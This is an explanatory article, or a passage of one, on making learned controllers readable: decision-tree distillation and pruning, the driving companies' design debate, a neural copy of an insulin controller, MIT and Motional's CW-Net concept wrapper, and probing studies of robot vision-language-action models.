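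Which of these times matters depends on the reader. A regulator with months to spare can read all 1,024 leaves to find a bad branch before it affects a patient. A maintenance engineer with 30 minutes can't read the whole tree, but she can take the sensor readings from the log and follow the ten tests that led to one bad movement. A surgeon with three seconds to object can do neither while the robot is moving, but studying a 32-leaf tree beforehand would improve her mental model of the machine.

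Five seconds per leaf is only an assumption, and some leaves take longer to understand than others. An oblique test, which compares a weighted sum of several measurements with a threshold, is easy to calculate but hard to picture, unlike a simple test such as "glucose is above 180". *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes programs built from oblique tests and reports that the programs match the performance of their networks and that people can explain and edit them.

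### What recent comparisons found

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 small policies of four kinds: linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and very small networks. To estimate readability without recruiting people, they rewrote the policies as plain sequences of Python instructions. They used the time a computer took to make one decision as a proxy for the effort of following that decision, and the size of the program as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

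No kind of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of score and readability on Pong, and a small network did on LunarLander, a simulated landing craft. The ranking also depended on whether readability was measured by decision time or program size. Trees made decisions faster than networks, but a network could be a smaller program than a tree of similar complexity. Neither measure shows that a person would understand the policy. For example, one linear policy in the study, for a car that must climb a hill, chooses its action by comparing three sums, the first of which is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575. The arithmetic is easy, but few engineers could explain why the formula makes sense.

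The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of how quick and compact the best policies could be. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The small networks failed there too, so the Seaquest result shows a limit of small controllers of any form.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, and compared each with the network it copied. The table shows six of their ten tasks, with the number of inputs taken from Kohler and colleagues.

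| Task | Inputs | Network's score | Tree's score | Tree as share of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 4 | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimmer (swim forward) | 8 | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| LunarLander (engines on or off) | 8 | 149 | 233 | 156% |
| LunarLanderContinuous (variable thrust) | 8 | 262 | 236 | 90% |
| HalfCheetah (run on two legs) | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d (walk on two legs) | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

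Rudin's expectation holds up well in the first four rows, but not for the two robots with legs. On LunarLander, the tree scored higher than the network it copied, possibly because the network had fitted quirks of its training and the simpler copy smoothed them out. The legged robots each have 17 inputs and six motors to control at once, and their trees lost about half the score.

These results understate what trees can do, because they depend on how well the algorithm searched for a good tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that even VIPER's trees performed below the best possible for their size. Ringer and Tokic also capped the number of leaves, and suspect that the cap explains the poor scores on the hardest tasks. VIPER's much larger HalfCheetah tree kept 96% of its network's score, though that network was weaker.

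The loss also depends on what the machine has to achieve. The 2026 HalfCheetah tree scored 5,023, which is more than either the tree or the network scored in 2018, if the two versions of the task are comparable. That is well above the 3,000 at which Kohler and colleagues count the task as solved, and it looks poor only beside a much better network. On Walker2d, the tree scored 1,815, which is above the pass mark of 1,500 that Ringer and Tokic chose but below the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues chose. A builder should therefore choose her own pass mark before seeing any scores.

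### Cutting a tree down to a readable size

Someone who can't spend 85 minutes on a tree can try pruning it. Ringer and Tokic count how often each node is used during test runs and remove the least used. They then run the smaller tree and keep it only if its score stays above a minimum.

On LunarLanderContinuous, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 reduced the score from 89.8% of the network's to 78.4%. By the estimate above, this cuts the reading time from 85 minutes to under 3. The smaller tree averaged 206 points, just over the usual pass mark of 200. The decline was erratic, though. Trees with 116 to 126 leaves reached only 52% to 62% of the network's score, and removing a single leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered its score to 64%. Scores also varied widely between attempts, so the 32-leaf tree's lead may be partly luck. A builder who picks the best tree from such a series should test it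 again on fresh runs.

Pruning branches by how often they are used is especially dangerous for physical machines, because the least used branch may be the one for emergencies. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the score after each cut. This check can protect an emergency branch only if the emergency happens during the test runs. If a car's tree has a branch for a child running into the road, and no child does so in the tests, pruning can remove that branch without lowering the score.

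### Programs and small networks

Some researchers argue that readable policies also cope better with distribution shift. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four papers that compared networks with policies written as short programs. They found that the networks could do as well as the programs in unfamiliar conditions after simple changes to training. These included giving the network the same few inputs as the program, using a simpler network, and rewarding caution, such as driving slowly. They still expect programs to do better on tasks that need certain kinds of algorithm, and call for benchmarks that would show this advantage. Until such results exist, a builder who wants robustness can try fewer inputs and a more cautious reward before replacing the network with a program.

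A very small network is a compromise between a tree and a large model. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared six compact designs by fitting a decision tree to each unit to describe when it becomes active. The neural circuit policy, a small network whose units follow differential equations, did best. In simulated walking and running, describing each of its units took an average of 3.9 cases, against 5.6 to 6.0 for the other designs. One unit in the HalfCheetah controller was most active when the runner was about to lose its balance, for example because a foot had touched down early. An engineer could watch that unit for early signs of a fall.

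These descriptions are after-the-fact explanations, because the network doesn't use the trees to compute its output. The compact part also receives its input from a separate perception network, such as one that processes images, and that network remains hard to read. For a robot that works from cameras, a neural circuit policy may make the last stage easier to follow, but it doesn't show whether the perception network detected the right things.

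### What the driving companies argue about

Car makers can't use a readable decision tree on raw camera images, so they disagree instead about whether the system should have to produce outputs that a person can read, such as a list of nearby objects, between the sensors and the steering.

Waymo and Mobileye both want driving systems to produce outputs that can be checked. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, explained its design in December 2025. It trains the parts of the system together, so a poor final path can lead to corrections in perception. The system still produces a structured description of objects and road layout, which Waymo uses for checking, simulation and training. A separate layer in the car verifies the paths the model generates. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, checks planned movements against published formulas, such as one for the gap a car must keep.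 In 2024, its leaders argued that end-to-end training moves the engineering work rather than removing it. For example, many people roll through stop signs, so someone still has to decide which recordings the network should copy.

Tesla and Wayve prefer end-to-end training. Tesla said in the release notes for version 12 of its driving software that a single network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads that work, argued in 2025 that nobody can write down all the judgements driving requires, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. He added that a fixed interface between perception and planning loses information. Wayve, a British company, holds that systems built from hand-designed stages and detailed maps are hard to move to new cities, while a network trained as a whole can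 adapt by learning from data.

In practice, the designs overlap. Waymo trains across its interfaces, while Tesla and Wayve have both shown networks that produce readable outputs alongside the motion, such as sentences about the scene or three-dimensional maps of occupied space. The designs differ in how the readable output is used. If a separate check can reject a path because the object list shows a pedestrian in it, the list affects where the car goes. If the list is only a by-product, the car may be steering on other information, and engineers have to test whether the two agree.

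Each side has identified a real weakness in the other's design. An object list has no good entry for a half-collapsed tent in the road, and a check that relies on the list will miss whatever the list omits. A network without an object list can in principle respond to the tent, but if it doesn't, its engineers have fewer places to look for the cause. The companies' statements don't show which weakness causes more crashes, because each company recommends the design it sells and none bases its claims on a public comparison that holds the car, sensors and training data constant.

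### A network that copies a known insulin controller

Some developers of insulin pumps start with an algorithm they understand, model predictive control, and turn it into a neural network. The algorithm uses equations for how the body handles sugar and insulin to predict glucose levels under different doses, then picks the dose with the best predicted outcome. A specialist can trace how it chose a dose because the quantities in the equations have medical meanings. But repeating these calculations requires a lot of computing from the pump's small processor.

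Boris Kovatchev's team trained a neural network to give the same insulin doses as the University of Virginia's predictive controller with less computing. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, lists that controller as the comparison. According to the university's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes used each system for 20 hours in a hotel. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original controller, and the network needed a sixth of the computation. A trial this short can show that the two systems perform similarly in ordinary conditions, but it is too small to reveal rare errors.

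The team then shrank the network from about 3,500 kilobytes to 11, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults who wore it for a week spent 66.4% of the time with their blood sugar in range, compared with 63.3% during a week on their usual treatment. They had low blood sugar 1.6% of the time with the network and 0.9% with their usual treatment. Six people are too few to conclude much from either difference. Their usual treatment was also a commercial system, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the algorithm with a network.

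The comparison of doses is more informative on that point. Of the small doses, 99% matched the original within 0.0317 units and 1% did not, which is about three doses a day at one dose every five minutes. No dose deviated while glucose was below 70 mg/dL, which is reassuring because extra insulin is most dangerous then. An assessor should also ask how large the biggest deviation was and how the patient's glucose was changing at the time.

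She can ask because the original algorithm still exists. An engineer can run any logged situation through it and compare its dose with the network's, so the original serves as a readable reference for a network that nobody can read. Few learned controllers have one. This network might lose its reference too, since Kovatchev hopes that future versions will learn from the pump wearer's data. The more such a version improves on the original, the harder it will be to tell from a difference between the two doses whether something has gone wrong.

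### When readability is cheap and when it is expensive

Choosing a readable controller tends to sacrifice little performance when the controller works from a few measurements that already have names, roughly ten or fewer in the comparisons above, and has few motors to coordinate. Any loss also matters little when the task has a pass mark, because a tree that reaches the mark is good enough even if a network could score higher. A slow control loop also helps. If a pump has five minutes to calculate a dose, its maker may be able to afford a faster processor and keep the original algorithm.

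Choosing a readable controller has serious drawbacks when the controller has to work from images or touch, when many joints must move together, when every gain in performance matters to the patient or passenger, or when nobody can list the relevant quantities in advance. In these cases, basing decisions on a short list of quantities may discard information the controller needs, and developers have to measure the performance lost to a concept layer as they would for a decision tree.

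The choice can differ between tasks within one machine. A factory arm that picks mixed parts from a bin needs a large network to find a grip. But a decision tree with a few leaves can set the arm's speed limit, which depends on little more than the arm's position, its speed and the distance to the nearest person. If the tree can override the network to slow the arm, it also acts as a simple fallback controller.

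Rudin's proposed rule would help with the unclear cases by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. For a controller, that means training both kinds and publishing their scores, the size of the readable controller and the pass mark. The buyer of a surgical robot could then see whether the unreadable controller improved the score by 1% or 50%, and decide whether that improvement was worth having.

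## Adding readable concepts to a trained driving planner

The driving companies disagree over whether a network's readable output should affect where the car goes. A team from MIT and Motional, which develops driverless taxis, found a way to make it do so in a planner that is already trained. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, replaces the planner's last stage with one that has to choose the car's path based on named concepts such as "close to cyclist". The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described the method, and *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026.

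The method relies on a concept layer, whose units stand for named ideas and through which the network must make its decision. Developers usually build this layer in from the start. They train each unit to match one human-supplied label, then feed the units' outputs to a simple final layer that makes the decision. A person can read the units, correct a wrong one by hand, and see whether the decision changes. However, the whole network has to relearn its task around the concepts. A wrapper instead keeps the trained network and retrains only the end of it.

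CW-Net follows an earlier wrapper by Kenny, the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net). PW-Net explains a decision by comparing the current situation with examples that a person chose beforehand, much as Rudin's bird network compares a photograph with stored parts. An engineer at a desk can judge whether two traffic scenes are alike, but a driver has less time and can read a CW-Net concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" in under a second.

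### How the original planner chooses a path

The original planner first encodes the scene, turning what the car's sensors have measured into a long list of numbers. It then proposes k trajectories, each a possible path with a speed at every point along it. For each trajectory i, the network combines the path with the scene into a second list of numbers, the features zᵢ. Its last layer, g, converts those features into a score, and the planner selects the trajectory with the highest score:

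sᵢ = g(zᵢ)

chosen trajectory = the i with the largest sᵢ

An engineer can read all k scores but learns little from them. If braking scores 4.1 and continuing scores 3.7, she knows that the planner will brake but not why. The difference in scores comes from the features, which have no names.

Motional did this work on an earlier experimental version of its planner, which *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) says performed competitively but had notable gaps. The test car also had a separate backup system that braked when a collision was close, and this system mattered in one of the road cases.

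### The new last stage

CW-Net removes the last scoring layer and puts two smaller parts in its place. The first is a concept classifier, which reads the features of a trajectory and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. The second is a new scoring layer that receives the concept scores and nothing else. In simplified notation, for trajectory i and concept j:

cᵢⱼ = σ(aⱼ · zᵢ + bⱼ)

s′ᵢ = w₁cᵢ₁ + w₂cᵢ₂ + … + wₘcᵢₘ

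The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets aⱼ and bⱼ, which determine how the classifier uses the features, and the weights wⱼ, which determine how much each concept counts towards the decision. Everything before the features stays frozen, so the wrapped planner encodes the scene and proposes trajectories exactly as it did originally.

The new parts have to learn two things. The concept scores should match human-readable labels, and the final choice should match the original planner's. A standard way to write the two errors is:

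L_concept = −Σ [yⱼ log cⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − cⱼ)]

L_copy = −log( exp(s′ at i*) / Σ exp(s′ᵢ) )

Here yⱼ is 1 if concept j is present and 0 otherwise, and i* is the trajectory the original planner chose. The first error shrinks as the concept scores approach the labels, and the second shrinks as the score of the original planner's choice rises relative to the alternatives. For the labels, the team used 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

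The new layer is trained to copy the original planner's choices, even when they are not the best ones. If the original brakes for no good reason, training rewards the new layer for braking too. This suits an explanation method, because a layer that corrected the planner's mistakes would hide the behaviour that people wanted to understand.

Kenny and colleagues also used a parallel variant, in which the original scoring layer still chooses the path and the concept classifier runs beside it only to supply the display. This variant cannot make the driving worse, but changing a concept score does not change where the car goes.

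### A worked example

Suppose the planner is choosing between two trajectories, one that keeps the same speed and one that brakes, and the concept layer has only three concepts. The numbers here are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car continues | Score if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Close to cyclist | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clear road ahead | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

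The continuing trajectory scores 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6. The braking trajectory scores 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.1, so the car brakes.

The engineer can now see where the difference of 1.5 comes from. "Approaching stopped vehicle" adds 2.1 in favour of braking, "clear road ahead" subtracts 0.6, and "close to cyclist" makes no difference because it has the same score for both trajectories. She can also test whether the explanation is faithful by lowering the stopped-vehicle score for the braking trajectory from 0.9 to 0.2. The braking total falls to 1.0, below the total for the continuing trajectory, and the car drives on, so the explanation passes this test.

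With the same numbers, the copying error is about 0.20 if the original planner also chose to brake and about 1.70 if it chose to continue. In the second case, training would shift the weights and the classifier until the new layer scored continuing higher than braking in scenes like this one.

### The traffic cone

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional test car with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. On a private track, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver concluded that the cone was causing the stops.

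The concept display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no stopped vehicle was ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's past training data and says the explanation helped the team predict the fault and eventually fix it.

Removing the cone was an experiment on the car itself, so its result doesn't depend on trusting the display. The car still braked without the cone, so the driver's theory is wrong, or at least incomplete. This doesn't prove that the stopped-vehicle concept caused the braking, since anything else at that spot could have caused it. The network's design supports that explanation, because the concept score feeds into the decision. An engineer could test it by replaying the recording with that score set to zero and checking whether the planner still chose to stop.

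A positive result would show the engineer which concept mattered but not what triggered it. The classifier reads features that have no names, so the trigger could be a kerb, a shadow or the layout of the lane. To find it, she would have to change parts of the scene one at a time, as the researchers did with the cone. Knowing the concept narrows the search considerably, because she can look for things that the network might confuse with a parked car.

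### The cyclist

Another fault was hard to notice because the car behaved well. The car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the display showed that the score for the cyclist concept stayed low, and the driver was more cautious around the cyclist from then on.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The planner had been choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and the backup system had been overriding them at close range. Citing the published paper, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist correctly, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use cyclist data. MIT News describes the fault more loosely as a failure of the model to detect the cyclist.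 The difference matters to an engineer repairing the system, because retraining perception would not have fixed the fault.

This is the most useful of the road cases, because nobody could have found the fault by watching the car. A car that stops for a cyclist looks safe whether the planner or the emergency brake stopped it. But the emergency brake acts late and may not stop the car in time at a higher speed or on a wet road. A driver who knows that the planner is ignoring the cyclist can slow down earlier.

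In the preprint's validation results, the cyclist concept had an F1 score of 0.00. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds. A score of zero means the classifier did not correctly detect a single cyclist, so the cyclist reading on the driver's display would probably have been low whether or not a cyclist was on the road.

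Such a reading can mean that the features contain nothing about cyclists, as was the case here, or that they contain the information but the new classifier failed to learn it, perhaps because cyclists were rare in the labelled data. The display looks the same either way, and the team could tell which it was only by examining how the planner was set up. In the second case, the original planner would have handled cyclists well, and the wrapper would have made the car worse at it. Anyone installing a concept layer should therefore check every concept's validation score before interpreting a low value on the screen.

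### The parked vehicles

The team used the parallel variant for the third case, which involved parked vehicles, so this case isn't evidence that CW-Net's explanations are causally faithful. The displayed concepts may still have helped the driver predict what the car would do, since the classifier and the original scoring layer use the same features.

That leaves two road cases for the causal design. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case, and all come from one company's experimental planner. The cases show that a concept display can expose a hidden fault, but not how often it would do so or how often it would raise suspicion about a planner that is working properly. To estimate those rates, a test team would need to plant faults in some runs and not in others, then count how often safety drivers tell the two apart.

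### How well the wrapped planner drives

Kenny and colleagues report that their driving metrics changed by less than 1% when they forced the planner's decisions through a short list of concepts. This could easily have made the car drive worse, since anything the concepts leave out should be lost. Tomov gives the same figure for the published work and presents it as evidence that explanations need not reduce performance.

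The result is encouraging, and it fits the finding that a controller can be made readable with little loss of performance. However, it is an average, and the planner tested has known gaps. A better planner might use finer distinctions that a concept layer would discard, so it could lose more performance. A large loss in rare scenes may also barely change the average. If cyclists appear in one scene in 500, a wrapper that failed in all of those scenes would lower the overall success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

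The preprint also reports an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95 for the new scoring layer's ranking of trajectories. If that is the share of choices that match the original planner's, the wrapped planner chooses differently 5 or 6 times in 100. As with the copied insulin controller, an assessor should ask how serious those differences are.

### What the online studies measured

The road cases show how one experienced driver interpreted the display, and the team ran online studies to test whether it helps other people. In the preprint, 120 participants rated their agreement with a mistaken belief about why the car had acted as it did. Mean agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The explanations weakened the mistaken belief considerably, but correcting a belief about a past event is easier than predicting the next event.

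The *Nature* version reports different studies with different numbers of people, so the preprint's figures don't apply to it. According to the Rundown, one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using data from 99 participants who had passed attention checks. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events.

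The comparison with speed and steering information makes the second study more convincing. Both groups received additional information about the car, so the content of the concepts is a likelier reason for the difference than one group simply having more to look at.

The team recorded real traffic in Las Vegas while a person drove the car, so the recordings don't show CW-Net controlling a car on public roads. The participants watched a screen and did not need to take the wheel. Better prediction should help a safety driver step in earlier, but the studies did not test whether it prevents crashes.

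### Which planner the explanation describes

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net makes decisions in a causally faithful way, and that this provides certain guarantees about its explanations. The claim is well founded for the wrapped planner. Its scoring layer receives only concept scores, so one trajectory can outrank another only because those scores differ. NVIDIA's experiments with Alpamayo-R1 showed that written reasoning from a vision-language-action model offers no such guarantee.

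The guarantee does not extend to the original planner, which has no concept layer. The original made its choices from the unnamed features, and CW-Net learned to make mostly the same choices using concepts, so the two could stop at the same spot for different reasons. When a company drives with the wrapped planner, the explanations describe the planner in control of the car. But if the company runs the original and uses the wrapper just to investigate it, the concepts are only a well-founded guess about how the original decides. This is close to Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations, though a company could answer it by replacing the original with a wrapped planner that drives almost as well.

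Suppose the concept classifier had misread the features near the cone and produced a high stopped-vehicle score. The wrapped planner would then have stopped because of that mistake, and the explanation would still have been faithful. But the original planner might have driven past. An engineer can check whether it would have by running the recorded scene through it. If the original also stops, the fault probably predates the wrapper, although its reason for stopping could still differ.

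The guarantee also covers only the planner, but passengers feel what the car's other systems do too. When the backup system stopped the car for the cyclist, the concepts did not cause the stop, so they could not have explained it. A display for the driver should therefore show which system is in control as well as what the planner is responding to. A simple label such as "emergency brake active" would have helped the safety driver immediately understand the stops for the cyclist.

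### When a concept score is wrong

A concept can cause the car's action even when it doesn't match the road scene. In the preprint, the concept classifier had an accuracy of 54%. When it named a concept, that concept applied to the scene 23% of the time (precision), and it detected 77% of the concepts that did apply (recall).

The 54% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common the concepts were. If all three figures come from one pool of labels, about 16% of the labels were positive. A classifier that always output "absent" would then have been about 84% accurate without detecting a single concept. CW-Net's classifier detects most of the real cases but also reports many false ones.

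False labels affect safety drivers and engineers differently. A safety driver who treats the display as a report on the road would be misled three times out of four. If she treats it as a report on the planner, she can use a false "approaching stopped vehicle" as a warning that the car may be about to brake for nothing. She needs training to read the display this way, because the words look like a description of the road. An engineer has more time, so she can compare each label with the camera images and investigate the mismatches as faults.

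### Concept scores that carry more than their names

In the preprint, the concept scores match their labels poorly, yet a scoring layer that receives only those scores can reproduce the original planner's choices with about 95% accuracy. This may be partly because many choices are easy. On an empty road, for example, almost any sensible score will rank driving on above stopping. It may also be partly because a wrong concept score can reflect the planner's own error, and so help predict what the planner will do.

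A third possibility, more troubling for readability, is that a concept score carries information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers who study concept layers have found that this can happen, and they call it leakage. Suppose the score for "stopped vehicle" is 0.71 in one case and 0.93 in another. A person would read both scores as meaning that the car is approaching a stopped vehicle. But during training, the network may have learned to produce the higher score when the car is moving fast and the lower one when it is moving slowly. The scoring layer can then use the exact score as a measure of speed, and a person who reads "stopped vehicle" can't tell that the decision depended on speed.

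Some leakage is hard to avoid in this kind of planner. If it compares 100 trajectories, ten of them might brake for the same stopped vehicle with slightly different force. The correct yes-or-no answer to every concept is the same for all ten. If the concepts carried only those answers, the scoring layer could not rank the ten, and the choice of braking force among them would be arbitrary. To match the original planner's choice, the layer has to use small differences in the decimals of the concept scores. The close match in driving performance is therefore a success, but also a small warning sign of leakage.

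With leakage, changing a score still changes the action, but the label is a less reliable guide to what the score represents. In the worked example, the engineer lowered a score from 0.9 to 0.2 and concluded that the stopped vehicle had caused the braking. If that score also encoded speed, she changed two things at once and attributed the braking to only one of them. Some newer designs represent each concept with a list of numbers, which can carry even more unnamed information.

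An assessor can estimate how much the planner relies on the exact concept scores by rounding each one to 0 or 1 and running the planner again. If it still brakes and continues in the same situations, the named concepts are enough to explain that choice, even if the exact scores determine how hard it brakes. If its choices change greatly, much of the information behind them was in the fractional values. The assessor can also try to predict the car's speed from the concept scores alone. If this works, it is worth checking whether the planner gets speed information from the scores, though the prediction alone would not prove that it does, since some concepts naturally go along with slow driving.

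### How the team answers these limits

According to the Rundown, the project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Tomov responds to the complaint that the planner was outdated by saying that its gaps gave CW-Net something to explain. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, since drivers would have learned little from a planner without visible faults. But it also means that the faults were large, and a missing data connection is easier to expose than a slight tendency to misjudge cyclists at dusk.

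MIT News reports that the researchers could extend CW-Net to more concepts and try other training methods to improve both performance and readability. More concepts would make the model less likely to encode extra information in the existing ones, because information such as "braking hard" could have its own concept. But each one needs labelled data and lengthens the list a driver might have to scan. According to the project page, safety drivers already needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production display must not distract them.

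Kenny also thinks engineers could use CW-Net's data to improve the system. The evidence best supports this use, because an engineer can replay a scene, set a concept score to zero and compare the result with the original planner's choice. A driver approaching a cyclist has only a few seconds to interpret one low number on a screen.

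## Reading a robot model's internal signals and its stated reasons

CW-Net's concept layer gives an engineer a named score that she can change to see whether the car's choice changes. Most VLAs have no such layer. To find out why a VLA-controlled robot moved, she can examine the numbers inside the network or read the sentences that some models write before they act. Either source may point to something that is present in the model but doesn't affect the motion. Both therefore need an intervention test like the one for faithfulness, in which she changes the supposed cause and checks whether the motion changes.

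### What a linear probe measures

A VLA passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. These numbers have no labels, so researchers use a linear probe, a small extra model that translates the list into a fact a person can use.

1. They run the robot many times and save the activations at one layer, along with a known fact about each moment, such as the height of the gripper.
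2. They find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts the fact.
3. They check the predictions on recordings they had held back.

The prediction is ŷ = w · x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If the predictions are accurate, the fact is "decodable" from that layer.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) built probes for four VLAs in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes for the gripper's position scored between 0.81 and 1.00, and probes for its next movement scored well below that. Most of these models receive the arm's position as an input, so it isn't surprising that probes can recover it.

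A good score shows that the information is there, but the later layers may not use it, and in several recent experiments they mostly didn't.

### Arms that reach for the wrong object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the instruction without changing the scene. The new instruction named a different object that was visible and within reach, and the team recorded which object the arm went for. They ran the test in six real scenes and in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that developers often use to train and test VLAs. FastWAM and LingBot-VA in the table are world-action models, which also learn how the camera view will change.

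| Policy | Setting | Went for the object now named | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real arm | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real arm | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Linear probes on the network's activations could still identify the newly requested object with high accuracy, even while the arm was reaching for a different one.

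The words did have some effect. Replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered π0.5's success on the original task from 98.2% to 64.9% in these simulated scenes. On another set of LIBERO tasks, where the scene alone doesn't reveal the goal, success fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. An instruction can therefore disrupt the robot's motion even when it doesn't determine the target.

Much of this comes from the training data. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) points out that LIBERO assigns only one task to each table layout, so a model can work out the task from the picture. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without any instructions and tested it on 24 simulated tasks, where it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. If a model can score almost as well without instructions, training does little to make it use them.

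Even a model that uses the words in its instruction may not use them to find the object. In one experiment in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), the requested object swapped places with another. Five of six VLAs went to the spot where the object had been during training. For three of them, the familiar scene determined the destination. For the π models, the instruction determined it, but led the arm to a remembered place rather than to the object in the image, although π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object. Someone who had only watched these models in familiar layouts would misunderstand how they work, because the object was always in the remembered place.

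### Where the instruction loses its effect

Many VLAs have a vision-language part that processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller action module that turns the result into movements. When the robot fails, engineers want to know which part caused the failure.

*ProbeAct* (2026) suggests that much of the error in failed episodes arises in the step from activations to movement. It tested a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT in 300 simulated episodes with rearranged objects, comparing each object's true position with a probe's estimate of it and with the place where the gripper first closed. In successful episodes, the probe was off by 3.4 cm and the gripper by 7.8 cm. In failed ones, the probe was off by 10 to 12 cm and the gripper by 34.9 cm. The gripper's large error is partly built into the comparison, since an arm that closes far from the object will usually fail. The probe's error also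 roughly tripled, so the internal estimate had got worse too, but it was still much closer to the object than the gripper was.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) intervened directly and compared five VLAs and one policy that takes no language, in more than 420,000 rollouts. In each VLA, a probe could tell with over 99% accuracy what kind of instruction the model had received, although kinds of instruction, such as an empty one and a normal one, are easier to tell apart than the names of two objects. The kind of instruction often made little difference to what the robots did. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

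They then recorded the activations in the action module while the robot did task A. Next, they gave the robot a different scene and the instruction for task B, and overwrote the activations in two late layers with the recorded ones at every time step. π0.5 retraced its movements from task A. Leaving out near ties, its actions were closer to task A's than to task B's 99.6% of the time. A random change of the same size had no such effect. If the recorded activations stood for an idea such as "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for a cup in the new scene instead.

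The result was weaker in other designs, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for the small model SmolVLA. In SmolVLA, the swap had a much larger effect in the action module (78.6%) than in the vision-language part (25.6%).

Grant and colleagues repeated the swap with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, using one task with a soft toy and another with blocks. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, but in none of the 49 runs without a swap. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs with a swap, the arm went to the old position, and it closed there even if the spot was empty.

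These experiments pass the intervention test, since changing the activations changed the motion. They are weaker evidence about ordinary operation. Without the swap, the same policy found the moved object, so its earlier layers must have been using the camera. The last layers of an action module would also naturally encode a location, because a movement has to end somewhere. The vision-language part is the place for an engineer to look for the choice of object. In four of the five VLAs, an edit there made the robot pursue a chosen goal without any instruction, and random edits didn't.

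*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) proposes measuring how much information reaches the action module. The measure takes the best probe accuracy in the action module and in the vision-language part, subtracts the accuracy of guessing from each, and divides the first result by the second. For example, if guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time, and the best probe is right 85% of the time in the vision-language part and 55% in the action module, the action module retains 30 of 60 percentage points, or half. An engineer can use a low figure to find where information is disappearing. As with any probe, a high figure doesn't show that the information affects the motion.

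### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that sorts the activations into candidate features without researchers specifying them in advance. It expands each list of activations into one several times longer, keeps a few of the largest values, sets the rest to zero, and approximately rebuilds the original list from the result. Because so few values are kept, each one tends to stand for something specific. Researchers then name each feature by examining the moments when it is strongest.

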